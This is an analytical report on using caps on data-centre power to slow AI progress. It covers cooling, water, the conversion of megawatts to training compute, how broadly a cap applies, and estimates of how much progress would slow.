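Air carries little heat for its volume. Removing 20 kW from a rack takes about one cubic metre of air a second if the air warms by 15 °C, and a 130 kW Blackwell rack would need seven. Liquid that warms by 10 °C can cool the Blackwell rack with a little over three litres a second. This is why the densest racks need liquid cooling. Liquid cooling still has room to improve. Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory cooler that removes 3,000 watts from each square centimetre of chip, using less than one watt per square centimetre for pumping.

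A legal limit of 20 kW a rack would not affect most ordinary data centres. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, a typical rack draws about 11 kW on average, and only 24% of respondents' sites have any racks of 30 kW or more. The Sanders bill includes a similar 20 kW test.

A rack limit is a weak restriction on computing, though, because operators can install more racks. An AI site with 80 MW of IT power needs about 615 racks at 130 kW each, or 4,000 racks at 20 kW. The 20 kW racks would take up much more floor space in total. Each would hold only about 11 Blackwell chips instead of 72, so developers would have to link many racks with longer cables, which is more expensive and uses more power. A rack limit would therefore act partly as a crude cap on networking, but the total amount of computing could still grow.

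A limit on cooling might work better on existing buildings than on new ones. If operators could not add liquid cooling to an old air-cooled hall, they would struggle to install the newest chips there. But they could spread the chips out or build elsewhere, so the limit would slow the reuse of old sites more than it slowed AI.

### Hot days and water

A power cap that applies at every moment restricts computing most when cooling needs the most electricity. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (Ren, Islam and Wierman, 2026) shows this with simulated sites in Virginia and Texas that use efficient liquid cooling without evaporation. Their PUE averages less than 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours, and these high-PUE periods can last 5–12 hours a day for several months.

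A 100 MW site has about 95 MW for its computers at a PUE of 1.05, but only 87 MW when hot weather raises the PUE to 1.15. Its operator could install 87 MW of computers and leave some power unused for most of the year, or install 95 MW and slow them down on summer afternoons. A cap on annual energy would not force this choice, because the operator could offset higher energy use on hot days with lower use on cooler ones.

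The same cap would also allow more computing in some places than in others. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models cooling across the continental United States. For systems that use outside air when it is cool enough, PUE ranges from 1.05 to 1.4 depending on the conditions. A 100 MW site would have 95 MW for its computers at a PUE of 1.05 and 71 MW at 1.4. PUE varies much less from place to place for systems that rely on chillers all year. A uniform cap would give developers an extra reason to build in cool regions, so it might move construction rather than reduce it.

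Water can make up for some of the hot-weather loss. Its evaporation cools the equipment or the incoming air, so the chillers and fans use less power. Ren and colleagues estimate that this lowers peak PUE by 10–30%, and they cite a Google estimate that it would cut peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10 in Central Europe. For a 100 MW site, that reduction would raise IT power from 74 MW to 91 MW.

Dry cooling can have a lower average PUE over a year than evaporative cooling and still need more power on the hottest afternoons, when a power cap restricts computing most. Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) found, using data from operating sites, that dry systems can match or beat evaporative ones. Zhang and colleagues found that dry cooling had the lower PUE in 76% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature they modelled, but they compared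 annual averages and assumed that the evaporative system's spray pumps run continuously above freezing.

A sudden cut in water supply could force an existing data centre to slow down if it had no other way to cool its chips. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, evaporative cooling uses a median of 1.2 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour that the computers use, so a site running 80 MW of IT power would consume about 2.3 million litres a day. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 29% of the city's water in 2021.

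New sites can avoid the problem by using dry coolers or by spraying water only on hot days. In the same model, spraying only above 30 °C cuts median water use by 98%. A water limit would have to be close to zero to affect such a site, and even then the operator would lose some computing only on hot days. Water rights are therefore useful for protecting a town's supply but unreliable for limiting AI.

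Water figures are also hard to compare. Some companies report all the water they take in, while others report only the part that evaporates or is otherwise lost. The use of recycled wastewater makes comparison harder still. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a summary of research funded by Amazon and published by the energy analyst Jonathan Koomey, found that seven of the twenty largest operators publish no figure for water efficiency.

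Governments can also limit the temperature of water that a site returns to a river, usually to protect fish. Such a limit does not cap the amount of heat, because an operator can dilute it with more water. Releasing 100 MW into four cubic metres of water a second warms the water by about 6 °C, and doubling the flow halves the warming to 3 °C. The limit might restrict a site in a hot, dry summer, when the river is low and already warm. It would not affect a site that releases its heat into the air.

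### Fitting more computing under a fixed limit

Ren and colleagues propose ComputeAmp, a system to help operators fit as much computing as possible under a site's power limit. It combines evaporative cooling, batteries and adjustments to the computing work. Software would choose among them hour by hour, based on the trade-off between the state of the local water supply, battery wear and the effect of slowing the computers.

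Researchers tested the idea in a simulation of a data centre in Austin, Texas, from July to September 2023. The computers draw 84.5 MW on average and 98.6 MW at peak, and the researchers tried limiting the site's power to 100, 105 and 110 MW. At outdoor temperatures up to 35 °C, dry coolers keep the PUE at or below 1.05. Above that, the site can either run chillers, which raise the PUE to 1.18, or use evaporation to cool the incoming air to about 35 °C. The researchers did not let the site slow its computers in the simulation.

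If the peak came on a hot afternoon, the site would need about 116 MW with chillers, which is over all three limits. With evaporative cooling it would need up to 103.5 MW, which is within the 105 MW limit but 3.5 MW over the 100 MW limit. Batteries can cover that excess. The smaller of the study's two batteries stores 25 MWh, so it could supply 3.5 MW for about seven hours. With chillers, it would have to supply 16 MW and would last only an hour and a half. The researchers likewise found that a small battery alone might not be enough under a tight limit.

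Under a 100 MW limit, an operator who planned for the worst hour with chillers could install only about 85 MW of computers. Using water and batteries instead would support 98.6 MW, about 16% more. The simulation is idealised, and the researchers call it a "directional illustration". It assumes that no water is wasted, and real equipment often needs air cooler than 35 °C. But the chiller baseline is also unusually efficient, and a chiller-assisted site with a higher peak PUE would gain more from evaporation.

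Ren and colleagues also estimate that evaporative cooling could make room for 10,000–30,000 MW of extra computing capacity in the United States by 2030. They compare a future in which every data centre built after 2023 uses it with one in which none does. Many new sites already use it, so the remaining gain must be smaller.

A government using a power cap to slow AI should expect operators to try all of this. That would increase demand for water in hot weather, when towns need it most, though operators could reduce the increase by filling storage tanks in advance. Batteries are less of a concern for the limit itself because they cannot raise a site's average power above the cap. They let the site use more than 100 MW for a few hours, but it must recharge them later within the same limit.

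### Facility power or IT power

That leaves two serious candidates, facility power and IT power. A cap on IT power would track computing more closely than a cap on facility power. If a site could supply at most 80 MW to its computers, better cooling, cool weather or extra water would not let it run more of them.

A cap on IT power would give operators less reason to save electricity on cooling than a cap on total power. A site with 80 MW of IT power might draw 84 MW in total or 107 MW, depending on its cooling, but both would count as 80 MW under the cap. Inspectors would need meters inside the building, and somebody would have to decide which equipment counts as IT. If server fans count, an operator who replaced them with pumps outside the servers would free IT power for more chips, even if the pumps used as much electricity as the fans. The same could happen with power converters, which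 can sit inside a rack or outside it.

A limit on facility power has a simpler boundary because it covers all electricity used on the site. It is easier to meter, provided the meters include on-site generation. It also encourages operators to cool efficiently, but that weakens the limit by leaving more power for computing.

A regulator can remove that weakness by assuming perfect cooling from the start. IT power cannot exceed facility power, so a facility cap of 80 MW also limits the computers to 80 MW. A site with the best liquid cooling could use about 75 MW of this for computing, while a site with a COP of 4 could use at most 64 MW. The second site could gain about 11 MW for computing by improving its cooling, but the regulator would know in advance how large such gains could be. The rule would mainly burden older sites and those in hot places, including many that do no AI work, unless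 it exempted them.

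## Setting the number of megawatts

To set a cap on facility power, a government needs to know how much computing a megawatt allows, which depends heavily on the chips. For example, keeping a 100-day training run below 10²⁷ FLOP would require a cap of about 410 MW if the developer used H100s, but about 40 MW if it used the latest chips efficiently.

### From megawatts to FLOP

The conversion is:

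training compute = (facility power ÷ all-in power per chip) × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × duration

All-in power is a chip's own power plus its share of the power used by everything else on the site. For sites that use the GB200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, Epoch AI estimates that servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the AI chips inside them. Switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that, and cooling and electrical losses add another 40% at peak. Multiplying these factors gives 2.44 watts of facility power for every watt the AI chips use.

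Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a range of 17–55% for past runs.

Take a site with 100 MW of H100s that use 1.4 kW each, all-in, and run at 40% utilisation for 100 days:

1. 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW is about 71,400 chips.
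2. Each chip can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so together they can do 7.1 × 10¹⁹.
3. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
4. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI has also used a figure of 1.5 kW per H100, which would lower the total to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

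NVIDIA puts 40,000 of its current chip, Rubin, in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip. The same steps give 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips use 16-bit numbers, as in the H100 example, and 2.4 × 10²⁷ if they use 8-bit numbers. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplication circuits and less data movement, so a chip can do more operations with the same energy. They are also less precise, so developers usually keep sensitive steps, such as adding up the changes to the model, in 16 bits.

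The figure of 40,000 chips is on the high side for training, because it is based on chips running below full power. At the highest setting, NVIDIA allows 227 kW for a rack of 72 chips. Adding 10% for other computing equipment and 10% for cooling and losses gives about 3.8 kW per chip, so 100 MW would power only about 26,000. NVIDIA also calculates the site's total speed from each chip's peak speed, which a chip held below full power may not reach.

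The table shows what 100 MW could do in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The GB200 row uses Epoch AI's estimate of 196 kW of facility power per 72-chip rack.

| Chip | All-in power per chip (kW) | Chips in 100 MW | FLOP, 16-bit | FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 71,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200 | 2.7 | 37,000 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, full power | 3.8 | 26,000 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
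| Rubin, NVIDIA's 100 MW design | 2.5 | 40,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |

Existing sites also differ in how much computing capacity they get from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the capacity of Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own chips, has slightly more power but only about 700,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

To set a cap, a regulator would run the calculation backwards, from a compute limit to a number of megawatts. To keep a 100-day run on Rubin chips using 8-bit numbers below 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have to set the cap at 63 MW at full power or 41 MW in NVIDIA's design. The cap would have to fall to 30 MW if the developer reached 55% utilisation, and to 15 MW if 4-bit numbers, which Rubin processes twice as fast, also proved good enough for most of the training.

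To be confident of the limit, a regulator would have to assume the most efficient combination that developers could plausibly reach, but it should ignore the highest advertised speeds. NVIDIA's figure of 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin relies on skipping zeros in the data, and *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that many engineers doubt this will work well. The figure for ordinary 4-bit calculation is 35,000 trillion.

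The 100 days are also an assumption, since a developer could do the same training in 200 days with half the power. Epoch AI already expects the largest training runs to get 10–20% longer each year through 2030.

### How a fixed cap loosens

How quickly a fixed cap loosens depends mainly on how fast chips become more efficient. Epoch AI put the improvement at 40% a year in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and still used roughly the same figure in *AI energy use* in 2026. An older Epoch AI analysis found that efficiency doubled only every three years, or about 26% a year.

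If the compute available under a fixed cap grows 40% a year, it doubles in about two years and reaches 5.4 times its original level in five. To hold compute constant, the regulator would have to divide the cap by 1.4 each year, a 29% cut. A 100 MW cap would fall to 71 MW after one year, 51 MW after two and 19 MW after five.

The chips in the table allow a rough check on this trend. Four years of 40% growth, from the H100's release in 2022 to Rubin's full production in 2026, would multiply efficiency by 3.8. With 8-bit numbers, 100 MW of Rubin chips does 3.2 to 5 times as much computation as 100 MW of H100s, which fits the trend well. With 16-bit numbers, it does only 1.5 to 2.3 times as much.

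Lower precision accounts for nearly all of the latest improvement. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 with 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit ones, because NVIDIA widened the relevant circuits only for the smaller formats. A rack's maximum power rose 1.7 times, from 132 kW to 227 kW, so at full power Rubin does slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the GB200. The table still shows a small gain because it assumes that Rubin sites need less power for cooling.

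A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training gets a one-time gain in efficiency, and moving to 4 bits gives another. After that, few bits are left to remove, so efficiency may grow more slowly unless chip designers find other improvements. A regulator setting a cap today could not count on that slowdown, since much of the gain from 4-bit training may be still to come.

Counting FLOP can also understate how quickly a cap loosens. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. One likely reason is that newer chips read their memory faster, which matters a lot when a model generates text. Rubin's memory bandwidth, for example, is about 2.8 times the GB200's.

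Better software can raise the output of chips already in place. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports a gain of up to five times in one month for a single model, DeepSeek V4. Engineers tend to find the easiest gains soon after a model comes out, so that pace is unlikely to last.

Operators gain from better hardware only when they replace their chips. Suppose an operator replaces a quarter of its computing equipment, measured by power, with the newest chips each year. Its equipment would average about 65% of the newest chips' efficiency, a lag of about 15 months, but that average would still improve by 40% a year. An operator that filled its site with new chips just before the cap began would gain nothing until it replaced them, and then its compute would jump.

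Cost limits how quickly operators can install new chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 rack at about $3 million, so filling a 100 MW site with them would cost around $1.5 billion. A cap would also give operators a reason to replace chips earlier, because new chips would be the main way to grow. They could sell the old ones to sites the cap did not cover.

### Running chips below full power

Operators can also get more computing from the same megawatts by buying more chips and running each more slowly. A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and its power use rises with its speed times the square of the voltage, so the last few per cent of speed take a lot of power. Chips also spend part of their time waiting for data, and slowing the processor during that time loses little performance.

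The MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center limits its processors to about 60–80% of full power for training and inference, according to MIT Sloan's *What is power capping?*. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (Zhao, Samsi and colleagues, 2024) examined a 60% cap on an MIT research supercomputer with 448 of NVIDIA's older V100 chips. It compared 19,676 jobs run under the cap with more than 100,000 run without it. The chips drew less power and ran cooler under the cap, and the researchers saw little effect on performance.

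This result is weaker evidence about a busy AI site than it seems. The cap was 150 watts per chip, and three-quarters of all the jobs averaged less than 95 watts, so the cap could seldom have slowed them. The researchers also did not assign jobs to the cap at random. They warn that users who notice a slowdown might submit more jobs and cancel out the energy savings.

Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a heavier load, training a language model called BERT. At 150 watts, training took 8.5% longer and used 12.5% less energy, so average power fell by about 19%. The same total power could then run 24% more chips, which would do about 14% more training after allowing for their lower speed.

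The Flatiron Institute, a research centre in New York, cut the maximum power of its chips from 400 to 225 watts and kept 90% of their performance. If only the chips used electricity, the same power could run 78% more of them and do 60% more computing. But the rest of each server also needs power. If it uses about half as much as the chips do at full power, as Epoch AI's estimates for the GB200 suggest, total power per chip falls only from 612 to 437 watts, which allows 40% more chips and 26% more computing.

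NVIDIA has built this choice into its newest chips. Rubin has standard settings of 2,300 and 1,800 watts. Chu and colleagues report that the higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% and its performance by much less. Several large cloud companies and AI laboratories already run their chips below full power, partly because electricity is scarce.

The latest tests go further by sharing power between racks. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to reach its maximum at once, which rarely happens. NVIDIA has software that checks each chip's consumption every few seconds and gives unused power to chips that need it. In tests of AI models serving users, NVIDIA cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without reducing the rack's output, which leaves room for 39% more racks. For Rubin, it cut the reserved power from 136 kW to 101 kW, which leaves room for 35%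 more.

NVIDIA has an interest in these results because it sells the extra racks. It also says that training leaves less power to recover. Chips in a large training run tend to reach peak power together, so when one rack needs more power, the others have little to spare. For training, the 14% and 26% gains may be a better guide than NVIDIA's figures, although they come from much older chips.

Without a cap, an operator often does better to run expensive chips close to full speed. Under a cap, power would be the scarcer resource, and more operators would slow their chips to get more computation per watt. Like better cooling, this would be a one-time gain. Even a 40% gain would equal only one year of progress in chip efficiency, and a regulator could allow for it from the start by assuming low-power operation when setting the cap.

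### Choosing what the cap covers

The effect of a given megawatt cap depends greatly on whether it applies to a building, a campus, a company or a country. A cap on each building would be the easiest to get around, because a developer could put up another building next door. According to Epoch AI, Google split the training of its Gemini 2.5 model across several nearby buildings. A cap on each campus would count neighbouring buildings together, but the developer could then link campuses in different places.

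To train a model across several sites, a developer gives each site a copy of the model and a share of every batch of training data. Each site calculates an update from its share. The sites then combine their updates and apply the result to every copy before starting the next batch. Because the sites need to communicate only once per batch, they can be far apart.

Epoch AI worked through a hypothetical example of training one AI model with 10,000 MW spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network would connect them. The model has 72 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the sites would take nearly five seconds to process each batch of data. Signals would take about 24 milliseconds to travel round the network. Sending the updates would take another 190 milliseconds if each link carried 6 million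 gigabits a second, around 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

Even if every chip stopped working during the exchange, training would take at most 5% longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated anything close to this scale. NVIDIA tested training a model with 340 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth of the size, across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Aigazine reports that training ran at more than 96% of its single-site speed. Companies are investing in the connections between data centres. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion.

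A very low cap on each site would make it harder to spread training across sites. In Epoch AI's example, the servers at a 300 MW site can send and receive about 44 million gigabits a second, which is enough for links to two neighbouring sites as well as traffic between its own buildings. At the same ratio, a 100 MW site would have about 15 million, slightly more than the 12 million that the two links need, and a 10 MW site would have only 1.5 million. But smaller models need less bandwidth, and much of today's training consists of copies of a model attempting problems, which is easier to spread out. A cap of 100 MW per site would inconvenience a large developer but probably would not stop it.

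Training over the ordinary internet is much more limited. Epoch AI calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits a second could send the updates for a model of only 560 million parameters in under a second. It finds that the scale of internet training is growing about 20-fold a year, but thinks the groups doing it are unlikely to match the leading companies' compute this decade.

Most companies would rather have one large campus, because linking sites adds engineering work, permits and points of failure. Epoch AI expects them to link sites only when they have no better option. A cap on each campus would rule out one large campus. Growth may do the same without a cap, since the largest training runs are on course to draw 4,000–16,000 MW by 2030, and Ostrovsky notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the largest American power plant can generate only about 7,000 MW.

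A company-wide cap would cover all of a developer's sites, so linking them would bring no extra power. But much of the industry rents its computers. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, for example, and regulators would have to decide whose limit those megawatts count towards. If they counted towards the owner's limit, a developer could get around its own cap by renting from several cloud companies. If they counted towards the user's limit, inspectors would need contracts and usage records, and measuring each developer's power would be harder.

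A company cap would also have to be extremely low to restrict a single training run. Based on the figures for NVIDIA's Rubin design, a company with 1,000 MW could exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks using a tenth of its power. Capping the whole company at 41 MW would prevent a 100-day run of that size, but would also end most of the company's service to customers.

A national cap would limit the total megawatts across all companies and sites. At the end of 2025, AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of around 30,000 MW, so even a strict national cap would probably leave enough for several very large training runs. The government would have to decide who got the power, and companies could still build abroad.

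A national cap seems best for slowing the growth of AI computing as a whole, perhaps with a company cap to stop one developer from taking most of the national allowance. A campus cap makes more sense for keeping sites small enough to supply or shut down safely than for limiting compute.

### A fixed, falling or indexed cap

A regulator can leave the cap unchanged, lower it on a schedule announced in advance, or adjust it as the measured efficiency of chips changes. The table compares these options over five years for a cap that starts at 100 MW. The scheduled cap falls by 29% a year, which would hold compute constant if efficiency grew by 40% a year. The figures assume that operators always have the newest chips.

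| Yearly growth in efficiency | Compute under a fixed cap | Compute under the scheduled cap | Cap that would hold compute constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.2 times the start | 0.6 times the start | 31 MW |
| 40% | 5.4 times the start | the same as at the start | 19 MW |
| 50% | 7.6 times the start | 1.4 times the start | 13 MW |

A fixed cap is the easiest to write and understand, and it may be enough for a government that only wants slower growth. World computing capacity grew by 160% in the past year. Once operators had made their one-off savings, a fixed worldwide cap would slow that growth to about 40% a year, and a cap that rose by 10% a year would slow it to about 54%.

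The scheduled cap controls compute much better than the fixed one even when the forecast is wrong. Its main drawback is that it leaves buildings and grid connections unused. Epoch AI estimates that construction costs about $9 million per megawatt of facility power, excluding chips. A site that went from 100 MW to 19 MW would therefore have about $730 million of idle construction. Owners would fight that hard, and those who built before the government announced the schedule would have a fair complaint.

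An indexed cap does not require a forecast, but somebody has to choose the index. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at full power rose by a factor of about 1.5 for 16-bit numbers and 3.2 for 8-bit ones. The first figure would lower a 100 MW cap to 67 MW and the second to 31 MW, so companies would argue over which to use. Artificial Analysis's Agents per Megawatt benchmark measures how many AI coding agents a system can run at an acceptable speed for each megawatt it draws. It could serve as an index for everyday AI use, but it does not measure training.

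The regulator would also have to decide which chips to base the cap on. If each site's cap depended on its own chips, an operator who bought more efficient ones would have its cap lowered, which would discourage saving energy. If the cap depended on the best chips on sale, operators with older equipment would have to cut their computing until they could afford to replace it.

An average across the industry would be a reasonable middle course, but it would need better data than governments have now. Nowicka recommends that Europe require large AI sites to report how heavily they use their chips and how much computing they get from each megawatt-hour. She wants to make good use of scarce grid capacity, but the same reports could supply the data for an index. However, a regulator with reliable figures for every site's chips could cap computing capacity directly and use the electricity meter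 as a check.

A scheduled cap with regular reviews would probably work better than a purely scheduled or purely indexed one. New chips arrive in generations, so equal yearly cuts would be too strict while operators waited for the next generation and too loose after it arrived. The regulator could publish the expected cuts several years ahead and correct them every two years or so, within a range set in advance. Owners would then know before building roughly how much power they could use, and a surprise such as a rapid move to 4-bit training would loosen the cap for only a couple of years.

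## Estimating how far AI progress would slow

A fixed worldwide cap on data-centre power would slow the growth of computing capacity from about 160% a year to about 40%. AI progress would not necessarily slow in the same proportion, because developers also improve their models in ways that need no extra electricity.

### What makes AI more capable

A model's capability depends on physical compute, algorithms, data and the amount of inference used for each task. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* treats growing compute for training and inference as the key to progress, but describes algorithms and data as crucial too. A power cap directly limits only compute.

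If new methods can match last year's model with a third of the calculations, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain.

The gain is hard to measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind the estimates could change them almost tenfold. Much of the gain may come from better data rather than better methods. A developer under a power cap could still pay experts to write and check training examples, which takes money and people but little electricity. But developers also produce a lot of data by running existing models, which would use some of the capped power.

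Inference matters because a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. Unlike training, which happens once, this uses extra power for every long answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that this burden may fade because the cost of reaching a given capability drops quickly. In the meantime, a company short of power could reserve long runs for the most valuable problems, including its own research.

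### A simple estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that physical compute would double every year without a cap and stop growing under one, while algorithmic efficiency would double every year either way. Effective compute would then double twice a year without the cap and once with it. If each doubling adds the same amount of capability, the cap would halve the pace of progress.

More realistic numbers give a similar answer. Suppose chip efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold, and physical compute would grow fourfold without a cap. Effective compute would then grow 4.2-fold a year under a fixed cap and 12-fold without one:

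pace under the cap = log 4.2 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.58

Progress would run at about 58% of the uncapped pace, so a capability level three years away without the cap would take a little over five years to reach.

The fourfold figure is plausible for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Chips also get cheaper, so each company's computing power may be growing faster than its spending. But the world's total computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the past year. If the estimate uses that figure instead, a cap would leave progress at 70% of the uncapped pace.

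There is some evidence that capability follows the logarithm of effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

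Models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families share nearly the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. In a comparison of models within these families, a tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. This relationship held reasonably well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Two families are also a small sample.

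With that relationship, effective compute growing 12-fold a year would double the time horizon every 7.4 months, close to the historical trend. Growth of 4.2-fold a year would double it every 13 months.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

The 58% estimate assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year under the cap. This is its most doubtful assumption, because researchers test new methods on the same kinds of chips that the cap would restrict.

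Some methods also work only in large models. Calero gives the example of training models to reason step by step, which would not have worked well on a model the size of GPT-2, however many experiments researchers had run. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

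Whitfill and colleagues build a model in which this dependence is complete:

yearly improvement in algorithms ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the gain from algorithms so far, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows. If E stays constant, the percentage growth rate of A therefore keeps falling. The growth rate of algorithms eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

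In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A cap that slowed compute growth from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year would therefore slow progress to 24% of the uncapped pace (log 1.4 ÷ log 4). Algorithmic progress would slow gradually after the cap began, because the adjustment takes months when compute is growing quickly and longer when it is growing slowly.

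The researchers also tried adding human labour, which a power cap does not restrict. They used an estimate that labour has about two-thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research, and assumed that staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. With the cap's growth rates, the same formula gives progress at 35% of the uncapped pace.

| Assumptions | Pace under a fixed cap, as a share of the uncapped pace | Years to reach a level otherwise three years away |
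|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold regardless; uncapped compute grows 2.6-fold | 70% | 4.3 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold regardless; uncapped compute grows fourfold | 60% | 5.0 |
| Algorithms improve threefold regardless; uncapped compute grows fourfold | 58% | 5.2 |
| Algorithms depend on compute and staff | 35% | 8.6 |
| Algorithms depend on compute alone | 24% | 12.4 |

The 3.5-fold figure is Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic progress, with a very wide margin of error. The figure barely affects the result, and the choice between the first three rows and the last two matters much more.

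One forecast compares AI progress under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, with progress if past compute growth continued. Under the slowdown, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability on those tasks would come seven years late. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability would grow from two years to seven.

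These forecasts explicitly assume that AI will not take over research and quickly improve algorithms without more compute. People who expect such a software intelligence explosion think AI labour could replace much of the missing compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that experts disagree sharply about whether it could.

The disagreement is largely about how easily research labour can substitute for computing. If AI gave a laboratory 100 times as much research labour but no more computing, and both had mattered equally before, research output would rise about 30-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 2 (easy substitution). With an elasticity of 1, it would rise tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, which makes the two complements, output would not quite double, because there would be too little computing to test most of the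 new ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, compute and labour were substitutes. In a second version, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as the best models grow, the two were complements. Four companies provide little data, especially over a decade in which the industry changed so much, so the study leaves the question open.

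Recent progress partly supports the optimists about software. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of AI agents' performance, argues that the speed-up in 2024 and 2025 made capability look less dependent on compute than people had believed. Companies had found new approaches, such as scaling up reinforcement learning, that used a small part of their total training compute. But it is hard to know how many such discoveries remain, or how many large experiments it takes to find them.

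*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the possible bottlenecks into human labour, data, and compute for experiments, inference and training. A power cap would limit all three kinds of compute. Even a company with AI systems that were excellent researchers would need power to run them, test their ideas and train the resulting model.

More efficient AI would partly offset the slowdown from a cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which better technology lets the same chips supply more research labour and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Both effects could continue under a cap. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether a cap would stop an intelligence explosion.

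Progress might also slow for reasons unrelated to power. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers. If that limit took effect first, a power cap would slow progress by less.

### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

The best recent evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing data and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

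METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

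AI assistance could make a cap look much weaker. Suppose it doubled the uncapped pace in the earlier example while physical compute still grew fourfold a year. Effective compute would grow 144-fold a year, with algorithms contributing a factor of 36. If algorithms kept improving that fast under a cap, effective compute would still grow 50-fold a year. Progress would run at 79% of the new uncapped pace, and almost 1.6 times as fast as before AI assistance. If AI assistance instead sped up progress 1.4-fold, the lower estimate, the cap would bring progress back to roughly its speed before AI assistance.

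However, Anthropic achieved its acceleration while its compute was growing rapidly. METR's finding about training compute does not show how much of the progress depended on extra compute for experiments.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in research compute may account for a lot of the company's faster progress. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI raised labour tenfold and experimental compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast; if compute also rose tenfold, it would be ten times as fast. A company whose researchers became more productive would therefore have a strong reason to give them more chips. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, and he thinks the result favours rules that restrict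 research compute.

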